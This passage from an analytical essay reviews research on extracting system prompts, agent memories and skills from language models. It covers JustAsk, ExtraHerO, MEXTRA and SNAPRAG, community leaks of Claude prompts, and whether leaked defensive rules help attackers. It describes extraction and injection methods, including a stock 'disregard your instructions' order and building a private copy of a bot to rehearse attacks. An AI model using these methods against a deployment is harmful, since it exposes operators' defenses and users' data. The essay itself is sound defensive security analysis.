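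They introduced *structural keyword matching* to find such cases. A language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as the bot's role, tool names, subject vocabulary and constraints. The score is the share of those terms that the copy contains. This score better reflects what an attacker wants, but it doesn't penalize invented content. For one stock-control bot, the copy from their best attack contained every keyword, but it also included duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as regulatory compliance and checking suppliers' reliability.

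Testing whether a bot running the copied prompt behaves like the original is useful when the concern is product theft. For attack patterns, the natural measure would be how many of the patterns named in the prompt the attacker can describe afterward. Neither of the two main studies from 2026 reports this count.

### JustAsk and the 41 models

Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, a coding agent that picks requests from a fixed menu they wrote. It favors the kinds of request that have worked on its current target while still trying others. They tested it in January 2026 and revised the paper in June. The tests covered 41 models: 12 that only their makers can run, 23 whose weights anyone can download, and 6 community variants. JustAsk had up to 20 attempts at each.

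Thirty-three of the 41 models revealed their hidden prompts after one request. The other eight, including GPT-5.2-codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so only when the agent spread its questions over a longer conversation. Extraction took 4.8 turns on average for models available only from their makers, compared with 1.3 for the community variants.

Zheng and colleagues didn't know the true prompts of most of these models, so they couldn't check the answers directly. Instead they calculated a consistency score,

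$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{same}}+s_{\text{different}}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between answers to the same kind of request and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the similarity between answers to different kinds. An extraction counted as successful if $C$ was at least 0.7. All 41 models passed. The researchers chose this threshold after looking at scores from successful and failed attempts, and the result is quite sensitive to it: 90% of models would pass at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

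The 100% success rate greatly overstates the quality of the extractions. Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, output the actual text of its hidden prompt. Another 29% of models produced a detailed account with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% produced only a basic identity and general statements about being helpful, harmless and honest, which Zheng and colleagues call weak semantic recovery.

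Some of the reported scores don't match the paper's descriptions of them. Zheng and colleagues say that MiniMax M2.1 needed one attempt and no further validation, yet they give it two consistency scores, each of which requires more than one answer. They also state in the caption for the full results that they recorded $s_{\text{same}}$ for 2 models and $s_{\text{different}}$ for 32, but they print both scores for all 41.

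### Agreement between answers is not accuracy

Developers train chatbots to describe themselves as helpful and careful, so a chatbot may give consistent accounts of its "instructions" whether or not it has any. Similarly, most hotel guests would give roughly the same answer if asked what the fire notice on their bedroom door says, including those who never read it.

In the worked example in Zheng and colleagues' appendix, one answer describes an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. The other describes an assistant that values helpfulness, safety and truthfulness and declines illegal requests. The researchers treat the similarity score of 0.891 as a confident success, but almost any modern chatbot could have written both answers.

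Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, which is good evidence that consistency tracks accuracy when a model has a prompt to reveal. But the correlation comes from tests on models that had one, so it doesn't show how high the consistency score would be for a model with an empty system prompt. Running JustAsk on such a model would have been an easy and useful control. The researchers do acknowledge in their limitations that, without a public prompt to check against, the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

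### Did the models have a prompt to reveal?

At least one important model that Zheng and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, probably had no operator's prompt to extract. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers a single interface to many companies' models. Programmers who use such an interface normally supply the system prompt themselves. The prompts that Anthropic publishes are for Claude's website and apps, and the company states that its updates to them do not apply to the programming interface. Anthropic or OpenRouter could still have added some other text.

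The record of that extraction fits this reading. Claude described its identity and principles but said it had no verbatim document, which may have been true. Zheng and colleagues scored the answer as partial and counted the extraction as a success after longer conversations.

It is less clear whether the other providers add hidden text, though some surely do. But 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on how JustAsk queried it, and still passed with a consistency score of 0.77. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text from other companies' models. They are probably right, which suggests that these models were answering from their training rather than from a hidden prompt, since an operator's prompt would usually name the model's developer.

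The 41 successes are therefore best read as 41 models that described their own behavior consistently. Some of those descriptions came from real prompts, but the study can't show how many.

Details that a model couldn't have learned in training are much better evidence. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the Claude Opus 5 system prompt about the suspension of access to two other Claude models under US export controls in June 2026. According to the passage, these events came after Claude's training data ends, so Claude knows about them only from this notice. If Claude describes the suspension without searching the web, the information must have come from its prompt. An operator can run a similar check by putting an invented detail in a test prompt and seeing whether outsiders can extract it.

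### Tests against known prompts

Extraction still worked well when the researchers had the true text to compare with the result. JustAsk's copy of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text xAI publishes. The copy included the name of a subscription plan and other product details that a model is unlikely to guess.

Claude Code disclosed its instructions as soon as Zheng and colleagues asked for them. Its subagents, helper models it starts for particular jobs, refused at first but disclosed theirs when Claude Code prompted them further. One of the recovered subagent prompts scored 0.94 against text that other people had taken from the installed software. Anyone could already read that text on their own computer, but the match shows that JustAsk had not invented the prompt. The copy is probably out of date. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*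 reports that the company shortened the prompt because its Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions.

Zheng and colleagues also compared JustAsk with the 2024 methods on a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, allowing each method three tries and measuring how similar the extracted prompt was to the true one.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
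| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize that JustAsk's score hardly drops on the hardest target. But Raccoon's handwritten requests did far better than JustAsk on two of the four models and tied with it on a third, so an attacker using an old public catalog without an adaptive agent would have done very well.

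Skill seems to matter even less than this suggests. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no special technique scored 0.80. JustAsk, a specialized system, scored 0.76 with three tries, overtook the plain request with five, and reached 0.89 with ten. A curious user could therefore have recovered most of what JustAsk did.

The results on finished products are more mixed. JustAsk scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools whose source code contains the true prompt. It scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on three closed products, although it's unclear what text the researchers compared the extracted prompts with. The researchers report that the extracted prompts included rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what content filters cover. This is direct evidence that some deployed prompts contain defensive text and that outsiders can extract it.

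An operator learns very little about how well a prompt is protected by asking the bot for it and getting a refusal. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive material and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected against direct requests. More than 70% of these leaked under the most effective rewording of the request. The models were mostly small or old, and the judge counted even a paraphrased fragment as a leak, so the rate for a current flagship model would probably be lower. But a fragment may be enough for an attacker if the prompt lists attack patterns.

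### Telling the model how people extract prompts

Operators often respond to this problem by adding more text to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested two such additions on four leading models of early 2026. Every test prompt began with the same kind of base text, which covered the assistant's identity, its principles and the subjects it should refuse. Some prompts contained only this text, some added one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and some added a 2,500-character "attack-aware" instruction. The long instruction listed the kinds of request in JustAsk's menu and told the model to give a fixed refusal to any it detected.

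The figures are again similarity to the true text, so lower is better for the operator.

| Model | No defense | "Do not share" sentence | List of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single vague sentence reduced average similarity by 6%, and the more specific list reduced it by 18%. On Claude, similarity was slightly higher with the sentence than without it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that attack knowledge makes a defensive prompt more effective, since the list protected the prompt about three times as well as the sentence. Neither defense fully protected the prompt on any model.

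However, Zheng and colleagues measured similarity only to the base prompt, so the study doesn't show how much of the list leaked. The list was the only part of the prompt that contained attack knowledge. If a model had revealed the whole list but not the base prompt, the test would have counted this as a good defense.

Leaking the list could even improve the defense's score. If a model repeats everything it was given, the list adds a lot of text that isn't in the base prompt, so the answer resembles the base prompt less than it would without the list. This effect could be large, since the sample base prompt in the appendix is much shorter than 2,500 characters. The list probably did cause some real refusals, because it gave the model exact instructions for refusing. But the 18% figure combines both effects, and separating them would require reading the models' answers.

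The base prompts are also a problem because Zheng and colleagues built them from the models' own answers in the earlier experiment. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself in its usual terms would therefore match the "true" text fairly well. Every score stayed above 0.5, and the researchers infer that attackers can still extract substantial information. That is hard to judge without knowing what a model scores when it has never seen the prompt, which might be close to 0.5.

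This list wasn't worth stealing, since the same paper publishes every technique on it. The techniques are also for extracting prompts rather than jailbreaking a model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an operator's private list of jailbreak patterns would stay private.

Zheng and colleagues call the 18% reduction the practical upper limit for protection through prompt text when the operator can't access the model's internals. That claim seems too strong, since they tested only one list. Sahu and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt's wording and structure, none of which named a particular attack, could greatly reduce leakage.

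### Long prompts and hidden output

Many commercial prompts are far longer than the ones in these tests, and many products show the user only part of the model's output. Li and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt or partly hidden output makes extraction harder.

Researchers tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were personas of about 100 tokens. The middle levels added output formats, tools and multistep procedures, and the fourth level added defensive text. The top level consisted of real commercial prompts of 4,000 tokens or more, some from public collections of leaked prompts. An existing attack recovered less at each successive level. Length, structure and defensive text increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made extraction harder.

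In the test of hidden output, the model wrote its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, and a script deleted everything except the final answer. The attack did worse again, especially on similarity of meaning. Many products already work this way for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so their operators get some protection without extra work.

These obstacles made extraction harder but didn't stop it. The researchers' automated attack, ExtraHerO, reached an average similarity of 0.75 across the 150 prompts, compared with 0.63 for the best older method. Measured by keywords, it was much less successful, recovering 31% on average. The standard deviation was about 30 percentage points, so the attack recovered a great deal from some prompts and almost nothing from others. An operator therefore can't safely assume that the attack would recover little from its own prompt.

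Li and colleagues then attacked six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer. Such agents mostly respond with clicks and keystrokes, which gives an attacker much less text to learn from. Direct requests recovered no keywords from any of them. ExtraHerO recovered 77% of the keywords from MobileAgent, between 17% and 35% from the other four, and 4% from SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. Similarity of meaning was at least 0.78 for every agent, even SeeAct, which is another reason not to rely on that measure alone.

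Finally, they added an explicit instruction to ignore requests for the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of keywords recovered and the similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the older attacks, PRSA and T-GPS, are from 2025 and are newer than those in the history above. The method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov is listed as output2prompt.

| Attack | Keywords, no instruction | Keywords, with instruction | Similarity, no instruction | Similarity, with instruction |
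|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 13.4 | 2.7 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| output2prompt | 1.1 | 1.8 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| RTS | 24.9 | 14.8 | 62.5 | 47.4 |
| PRSA | 5.4 | 7.4 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| T-GPS | 19.8 | 12.8 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| ExtraHerO | 49.9 | 14.6 | 81.4 | 72.6 |

ExtraHerO recovered fewer than a third of the keywords it otherwise would have, while its similarity score fell by only about a tenth. This may help explain why the "do not share" sentence looked so weak in the JustAsk experiment, which measured only similarity. A model that obeys such a sentence might still describe its job in general terms but leave out the details, which is where attack patterns would be. So a one-line instruction is probably more useful than the 6% figure suggests.

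This result calls for caution because ExtraHerO's score without the instruction is 49.9% here but 30.9% in the main experiment, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also note that none of the attacks was designed to get around a defense, and an adaptive attacker would do better. The instruction didn't hinder output2prompt or PRSA, though neither recovered much anyway. Both infer the prompt from a bot's answers to innocent questions, so the bot has no forbidden request to refuse.

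All the targets ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may more reliably follow an instruction to keep the prompt secret, but attackers also have newer models, and these experiments don't show which side has gained more. Li and colleagues separately test whether the recovered text makes a later attack more successful (premise 3).

### The Claude prompts that outsiders published

During 2026 a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator published what appear to be the full prompts of several Claude models, typically within hours of release. *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), covers the September release. The site's November article, *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), covers Fable 5.2 and gives figures for the earlier versions. The lengths below are in characters.

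| Model | Outsider's copy | Official version | Tools in the outsider's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | about 120,000 | not given | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 | more than 275,000 | about 27,000 | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 | 953,659 | 31,881 | 128 |

Much of the gap in length comes from counting different things, though both articles treat it as the exposure of a secret. By 凤凰网's breakdown of the Fable 5.2 copy, about 330,000 characters define the tools and 428,000 belong to 44 "skills", which are manuals for jobs such as editing spreadsheets or booking a table by phone. Rules on behavior, memory and safety take up about 196,000 characters. Those rules alone are six times the length of the official text, while the whole copy is thirty times as long. The copy also reportedly came from Claude Code, whereas the official text is for the chat apps, so the two were not meant to match.

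The model also seems unlikely to read all of this in every conversation. At roughly four characters per token, the whole copy would be nearly 240,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, with a context window of one million tokens and a price of $8 per million input tokens. The copy would fill about a quarter of the window and cost almost two dollars at list price before the user typed anything. Claude probably loads at least some of the manuals only when a task needs them.

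Anthropic acknowledges other versions of the core prompt, so unpublished text exists. The company's pages don't list the lengths of those versions, and the character counts come from the two news articles.

Willison found a small piece of the unpublished text by asking about it. The official prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentions a tool for ending abusive conversations, but when he asked, Claude described detailed rules for using it. Claude said these rules come from separate blocks that follow the core prompt, as do the rules for memory, web search and creating files. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the JustAsk study, but this account agrees with what Anthropic says, and the rules were specific enough that Claude probably read them somewhere.

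The outsider's copies are harder to authenticate. The copy of the Fable 5 prompt includes Anthropic's description of its products from the official text. This proves very little, because anyone could paste the public text into a forgery. The tool definitions are better evidence, because a forger would have to invent dozens of working interfaces that users could check against the product.

If the Fable 5.2 copy is accurate, the unpublished rules contain some attack patterns. 凤凰网 reports that they require Claude to treat anything its tools read as data, not instructions, and to disregard messages in Anthropic's name announcing that its safety limits no longer apply. Both patterns are well known, so attackers learn little except that Claude's rules cover them. Still, the unpublished text slightly raises the lower bound that the official texts set.

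Pliny's releases also make the difficulty of extraction matter less for widely used chatbots. Most users couldn't have extracted the prompts themselves, but after the first few hours they could read the posted text. In the arithmetic for premise 4, $q$ was the share of attackers who hold the text. For such a chatbot, $q$ depends mostly on whether one skilled person extracts the prompt and posts it, so its operator should probably plan for a $q$ close to 1. A small shop's refund bot may never attract anyone skilled and patient enough to do this, so the average attacker's skill still matters there.

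## Is a defense memory harder to extract than a prompt?

A defense memory is usually harder to extract than a prompt because the model sees only the few entries that match the current input, and an outsider's inputs mostly match entries about attacks they already know. But once an entry reaches the model, it seems no harder to extract than prompt text. Researchers have recovered large shares of agent memories and document databases, although they targeted user records, documents and work instructions rather than defense rules. The protection comes mainly from the matching, so it weakens when the matching is loose or when the memory contains attacks from many sources.

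### Where an entry can surface

The answering model reads the whole system prompt in every conversation, so one successful request can recover all of it. A defense memory is stored in a database outside the model, and an outsider can extract an entry only through a component that has received it.

In Hu and Hooi's rule memory, some model calls receive far more than two rules. The labeling call gets every label in the memory, and the calls that search for similar rules and write new ones get lists of rules. But these calls return a few short lines to the software, and the user never sees those lines. The answering call is exposed because the user sees its output and its instructions for a firm refusal include the rule. Hu and Hooi limit that refusal to 80 words, but a one-sentence rule fits easily within that limit, and they don't tell the model to keep the rule secret.

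Their appendix also lists "the current rule memory" as part of the answering model's instructions, which seems to conflict with the limit of two rules in the main text. If an operator followed the appendix, every conversation would contain the full list of rules, and the memory would be about as easy to extract as a prompt.

In MEMBRANE, the chatbot has no attack description to repeat, because Choi and colleagues have the guard return only "safe" or "unsafe".

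Logs can also expose memory entries. Many agent products show customers the steps behind a result so that they can check the work. If one of those steps is a memory lookup, the entry may appear on screen word for word. Even steps that don't contain the text can reveal a good deal about it. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), for example, infers an agent's hidden instructions from the steps the agent displays.

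Finally, an agent may pass stored text to an outside service. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a medical appointment and sends health details from its memory to the clinic's software without the user's consent. An agent could presumably send defense rules from its context in the same way.

### How much of a store outsiders have recovered

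*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack meant to make an agent repeat earlier users' requests stored in its memory. The tests used a hospital-records agent and a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o.

In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) attacked chatbots that answer questions from a private document database. Their software writes each new query by altering text it has already recovered, which steers the search toward parts of the database it hasn't reached. Gao and colleagues studied an attacker who runs a tool that the victim's agent calls. In the table, an attempt is one query, except in the last two rows, where it is one user request that leads the agent to the malicious tool.

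| Target | Items stored | Attempts | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent (MEXTRA) | 200 | 30 | 25% |
| Shopping agent (MEXTRA) | 200 | 30 | 13% |
| Three document databases (SNAPRAG) | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 69–79% |
| Two document databases (SNAPRAG) | 1,000 each | 1,000 | 92–97% |
| One user's memory (Gao and colleagues) | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| One user's memory (Gao and colleagues) | 200 | 20 | 47% |

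These rates aren't directly comparable, since the stores, models and attackers differ. SNAPRAG also ran only against open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it counted a document as recovered if the copy's wording was fairly close to the original. But the number of queries is not much of an obstacle, because SNAPRAG recovered half of each database with 208 to 997 queries, which software can send automatically.

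In the MEXTRA tests, 83% of the prompts to the hospital agent and 87% of those to the shopping agent extracted every record the agent had retrieved. The attack still recovered few records overall because different prompts often retrieved the same ones.

A general safety filter helped only somewhat. When Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check the chatbot's input and output, their attack still recovered between 51% and 96% of the documents. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and a request for stored documents often contains none. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested a classifier that looked for extraction attempts. It blocked most queries from five of six attacks but did little against the sixth, which asked ordinary-looking questions and never requested the stored text.

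### Instructions that load only when needed

User records are a fairly poor stand-in for defense rules. Skills, like the manuals in the outsider's copy of the Fable 5.2 prompt, are a closer match because an agent loads them only when a task requires them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, tried to extract a skill from agents running on five commercial models. They sent each request up to three times. Requests that used no special technique recovered the complete text 48% of the time on average. The target was a popular public skill standing in for a secret one, so some models may have seen its text in training. Still, loading the skill's instructions only when needed evidently did little to protect them once loaded.

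A defense memory differs from a skill at the matching step. The agent uses a skill's name and short description to decide when to load it, and a customer usually knows what the service is for, so anyone can request a task that makes the agent load the skill. A defense memory gives no outward sign of which attacks it covers.

An attacker may not need the text. In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt hidden skills by submitting ordinary tasks and studying the results, without asking for the instructions. With about 32 tasks per skill, their copies recovered 36% to 87% of the original skill's performance gain, depending on the model. Access to the agent's displayed steps barely improved the best result, so hiding those steps would not have stopped this attack. With a defense rule, the result to study is a refusal, and how much an attacker can learn from refusals alone is a separate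 question.

### The assistant that kept its prompt

One recent case is evidence against the assumption that text is safer in a memory than in a prompt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes an authorized attack by the security company Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant. The team made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 recovered nothing, and no attempt recovered the system prompt.

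The assistant did leak almost everything else. The team obtained the tools it called, the data it sent to them, the output of its safety classifier, and documents it had retrieved, including internal procedures written for support staff.

El Yadini attributes this to a guardrail that checked users' questions but not the assistant's answers, and argues that only filtering the output reliably fixes the problem. The assistant had learned to refuse questions about itself, but this apparently didn't extend to the documents it retrieved. If the customer had kept attack rules in the same knowledge base, they would probably have leaked with the procedures, though a list in the prompt might not have.

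The case involves one system, which the customer hadn't yet released to the public, and the published demonstration uses a simpler imitation of it. The case therefore can't show how common the weakness is, but it does show that a test for prompt leaks doesn't cover the memory.

### Twenty-four rules, two at a time

Suppose the online shop moves its warnings about refund fraud from the prompt to a memory with 24 rules, and the bot receives two of the rules with each message. As a worst case, suppose the bot always repeats the rules it receives.

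If the software picked the two rules at random, an outsider would need about 45 messages to see them all. When $m$ rules are still unseen, each rule shown has an $m/24$ chance of being new, so the next new one takes about $24/m$ rules, or $12/m$ messages. Adding this up from $m=24$ down to $m=1$ gives

$$12\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{24}\right)\approx 45$$

Most of the rules appear well before the 45th message. The outsider sees half of them after about 8 messages and 20 rules after about 20 messages, while the last rule alone takes 12 messages on average. Extracting all the rules in 45 messages takes perhaps an hour longer than extracting a prompt that leaks in one.

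But a memory that picked rules at random would be useless as a defense. The software is supposed to show a rule when a message resembles the attack that the rule describes. Suppose each rule appears only in response to its own trick. An honest customer asking about a parcel then sees no rules. If the outsider knows 10 of the 24 tricks, they can bring up those 10 rules but will never see the other 14, however many messages they send.

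The outsider still learns from the 10 rules that the shop expects these tricks and how it describes them, though much of this was already clear from the refusals. The one new idea in the leaked paragraph, the photograph of someone else's broken lamp, stays hidden from anyone who hasn't already thought of it. This matters more for premise 3 than the number of messages does, because the text that is easiest to extract helps the outsider least.

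In the MEXTRA results, the attack prompts reached far fewer different records than random retrieval would have. If each of the 30 prompts had retrieved three random records from the shopping agent's 200, they would have reached about 73 different records, but they reached 27. For the hospital agent, which retrieved four records at a time, random retrieval would have reached about 91, and the prompts reached 55. The prompts were variations on one request, so they kept matching the same records.

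A better-informed attacker can extract more records. When the MEXTRA prompts covered a wider range of subjects, 50 of them retrieved 84 of the shopping agent's records, compared with 35 before. Anyone can name product categories, but an attacker targeting a defense memory would have to name kinds of attack they don't know about.

### Loose matching

Real matching is rarely as strict as in this example. When a suspicious message fits no stored label, Hu and Hooi's system searches more loosely for similar rules and can retrieve one about an attack the sender has never heard of.

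Even rare mismatches can eventually expose every rule. Suppose one message in ten brings up two of the shop's 24 rules at random. An attacker would then need about 380 messages to collect the 14 unfamiliar rules, which strict matching would have kept hidden. That is well within the number of messages allowed in the SNAPRAG tests, although a shop might notice one account sending hundreds of odd refund requests. Hu and Hooi report that the looser search runs only occasionally once the memory has settled, but they don't say how often it picks a rule about a different attack.

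Systems that always fetch the nearest entries are more exposed. Safety Context Retrieval gives the examples it fetches to the answering model, so it works much like the document databases that SNAPRAG attacked. But most of its examples are plain harmful requests, and an extraction attack would have to find the much smaller number of real attack prompts among them.

MEMBRANE's search is also loose, and its filter receives every cell with each request while the memory holds 15 or fewer. This is tolerable only because the filter and the guard don't write to the user. An operator who copied this search but gave the cells to the chatbot would lose much of the benefit of having a memory.

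One remedy is to retrieve an entry only if it meets a minimum similarity to the query. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a high enough threshold reduced retrieval to close to zero for nearly every attack, but it also made the system miss much of the material that legitimate questions needed. In a defense memory, such misses would weaken security, since a reworded version of a known attack might no longer retrieve the rule written to stop it.

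### Pooled and separate stores

A store can also reveal unfamiliar attacks if its rules come from attacks on many different targets. Suppose a security vendor runs one defense memory for many shops, so that an attack on one shop produces a rule that protects the rest. An outsider can look for the shop whose bot leaks most easily and may learn tricks that other people used on other shops. The outsider could also sign up as a customer of the vendor and read the fetched rules in their own logs.

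If each shop has its own memory store, the store can leak only information about attacks on that shop. But it still combines what many outsiders tried, so one cheat may see a rule based on another cheat's success. Only a separate store for each user would prevent that.

Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 already tie each user's ordinary memory to an identifier that other users can't access, which blocks attacks like MEXTRA outright. The agents in the MEXTRA tests didn't separate memories by user. But separation doesn't help when the victim's own agent sends the data out, and the 80% recovery rate in the table came from a single user's memory.

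A separate store for each user makes little sense as a defense against jailbreaks. The user is the attacker, so the store would be built only from that person's own successful jailbreaks, and a new account would start with an empty store. Stores that protect against jailbreaks therefore have to pool knowledge across users, which creates some risk of a leak.

Prompt injection is different because the user is the victim. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) gives each user a separate library of attack descriptions, mainly because users differ in what they want an agent to do. After 80 attacks, the library held 2.44 entries on average, and the cumulative attack success rate had fallen from 35% after the first five attacks to 6.1%. Such a small library has little to leak, and its entries leave out account names, web addresses and other details of the original incident.

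The drawback is that the library isn't much use to a user until some attacks on them have succeeded. To reduce this problem, Weng and colleagues also tested libraries that started with a few general entries, which volunteers had written from common security knowledge without seeing the attacks. An operator could split a jailbreak memory in a similar way, sharing rules about well-known attacks with every customer but keeping a rule about an unpublished attack in the store of the customer it came from. The other customers would then lack protection against the unpublished attack, which they are least likely to have seen.

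## Does the leaked text make attacks more successful?

Leaked defensive text probably helps some attackers, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much a list of attack patterns helps them. The best-known increase in attack success, from 13% to 77%, comes from an experiment that used general system prompts and changed the wording of the attack when it added the leaked text. In tests of related questions, the increase ranges from about one percentage point to more than eighty, depending on what the attacker can do with the knowledge. These tests also give some reason to think that rules about what a defense allows help attackers more than its descriptions of attacks do.

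### Four kinds of help

Someone who reads a leaked defense may learn an attack they didn't know, notice one that the defense doesn't cover, find out exactly when the defense lets a request through, or build a private copy of the system to practice on.

Leaked text could teach attackers new attacks mainly when it describes patterns that an operator collected from its own traffic. Choi and colleagues tested MEMBRANE only on published methods, which attackers can already look up. Even when the leaked pattern is new, the reader has only a description and must still turn it into a working attack.

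A list also shows what the operator hasn't thought of. Suppose a cheat knows ten refund tricks, and the shop's bot is ready for nine of them. To keep things simple, the nine always fail and the tenth always works. A cheat who has read the list picks the right trick at once. A cheat who hasn't read it must guess, and after trying $n$ different tricks has an $n/10$ chance of having found the one that works. The list therefore raises the chance of success by

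$$1-\frac{n}{10}$$

The list raises a cheat's chance of success by 90 percentage points with one try, by 50 with five, and not at all with ten. So it helps a lot against a shop that closes an account after one suspicious claim, but not against one that lets people keep trying.

Real gaps are smaller. When Choi and colleagues withheld a method from MEMBRANE's memory, attacks using that method succeeded about twice as often on average, though part of the difference may be due to the memory being smaller.

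The conditions for allowing a request are the easiest part of the leaked text for an attacker to use. For example, a cheat who knows which excuse a shop accepts for a missing receipt can give it in a single message.

An attacker can make a private copy of the bot by giving the leaked prompt to the same model, then try hundreds of messages on it and send the real bot only the one that worked, so the shop never sees the failures. Exact wording probably matters more for this use than for the others, because a small change in a prompt can change which attacks succeed. The copy lacks anything else the shop runs, such as a payment check or an external classifier.

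When most attack patterns are already in public papers, the allow conditions probably matter most because they are specific to one operator and easy to use. A private copy may matter more to an attacker with automated tools, especially if the real system limits or monitors repeated attempts. Knowing the gaps mainly saves the attacker some attempts. New patterns matter least, unless the defense draws on unpublished attacks.

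### From 13% to 77%

Li and colleagues write adversarial utility as a difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

$$\text{adversarial utility}=\text{ASR}_{\text{with text}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without text}}$$

The leaked text's effect on attack success is $a_2-a_1$ in the arithmetic for premise 4. It can be negative, because wrong information can mislead an attacker. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) gives a small example. Attacks that correctly named the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, while attacks that used wrong names did slightly worse than attacks that named neither.

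Li and colleagues then measured adversarial utility on a GPT-4o chatbot, using the system prompts from their extraction tests. An attack meant to make the bot print a fixed, harmless sentence succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% with a copy extracted by ExtraHerO, their own method. They also tested copies from older methods, and the table lists each method's result beside the share of the true prompt's important terms it recovered.

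| Source of the extracted text | Keywords recovered | Attack success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 |
| RTS | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 |

The subtraction isolates the effect of the extracted text only if nothing else changes, but the attack's wording changed too. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker bluntly ordered the bot to disregard its instructions, which is perhaps the most familiar injection and one that developers train models to resist. With an extracted prompt, the attacker dropped that order and presented the harmless sentence as a routine acknowledgment. The second version might well have done better even without any extracted text.

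The results for output2prompt support this suspicion. Its copies contained only 0.3% of the keywords, yet attack success still tripled. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only a few critical constraints from the prompt and tolerates errors in the rest. That might explain the T-GPS result, but output2prompt's copies had hardly any constraints to use. If output2prompt's whole gain came from the new wording, then ExtraHerO's better text added about 36 points, which is still a large effect. Success also rises roughly in line with the quality of the copy.

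However, the attacker only pasted the copied text into the attack message and didn't use the information in it. Li and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of extraction as having a stand-in for the real prompt, but this test didn't use the copy that way. The copy probably helped by making the message resemble the bot's own instructions, which is close to the explanation they offer for a similar result on agents. A prompt about stock control would presumably work as well for this as a list of jailbreaks.

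The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether leaking attack knowledge in particular is dangerous. The 150 prompts were general, and although some included defensive text, none was a list of attack patterns. An operator who deleted every attack description would still have a prompt that an attacker could extract and paste. The target output, a harmless sentence, was also easy to get because a model has much less reason to refuse it than the content that jailbreakers want.

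The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 6.67%, but it is 27 points when calculated from the table. The 6% improvement in the abstract seems to be ExtraHerO's lead over the next-best extraction method, rather than the gain from having the leaked text.

The tests on agents isolate the effect of the leaked text somewhat better, because the attacker gave the blunt order in both conditions. The extracted prompt was used to replace a vague demand with a specific action that the agent could perform. Li and colleagues report that this made attacks much more successful, except on the web agent BrowserUse, where success dropped. So an attacker gains from knowing the names of a system's tools and how to invoke them. These are product details rather than attack patterns, and most agents can't work without them.

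### The conditions for saying yes

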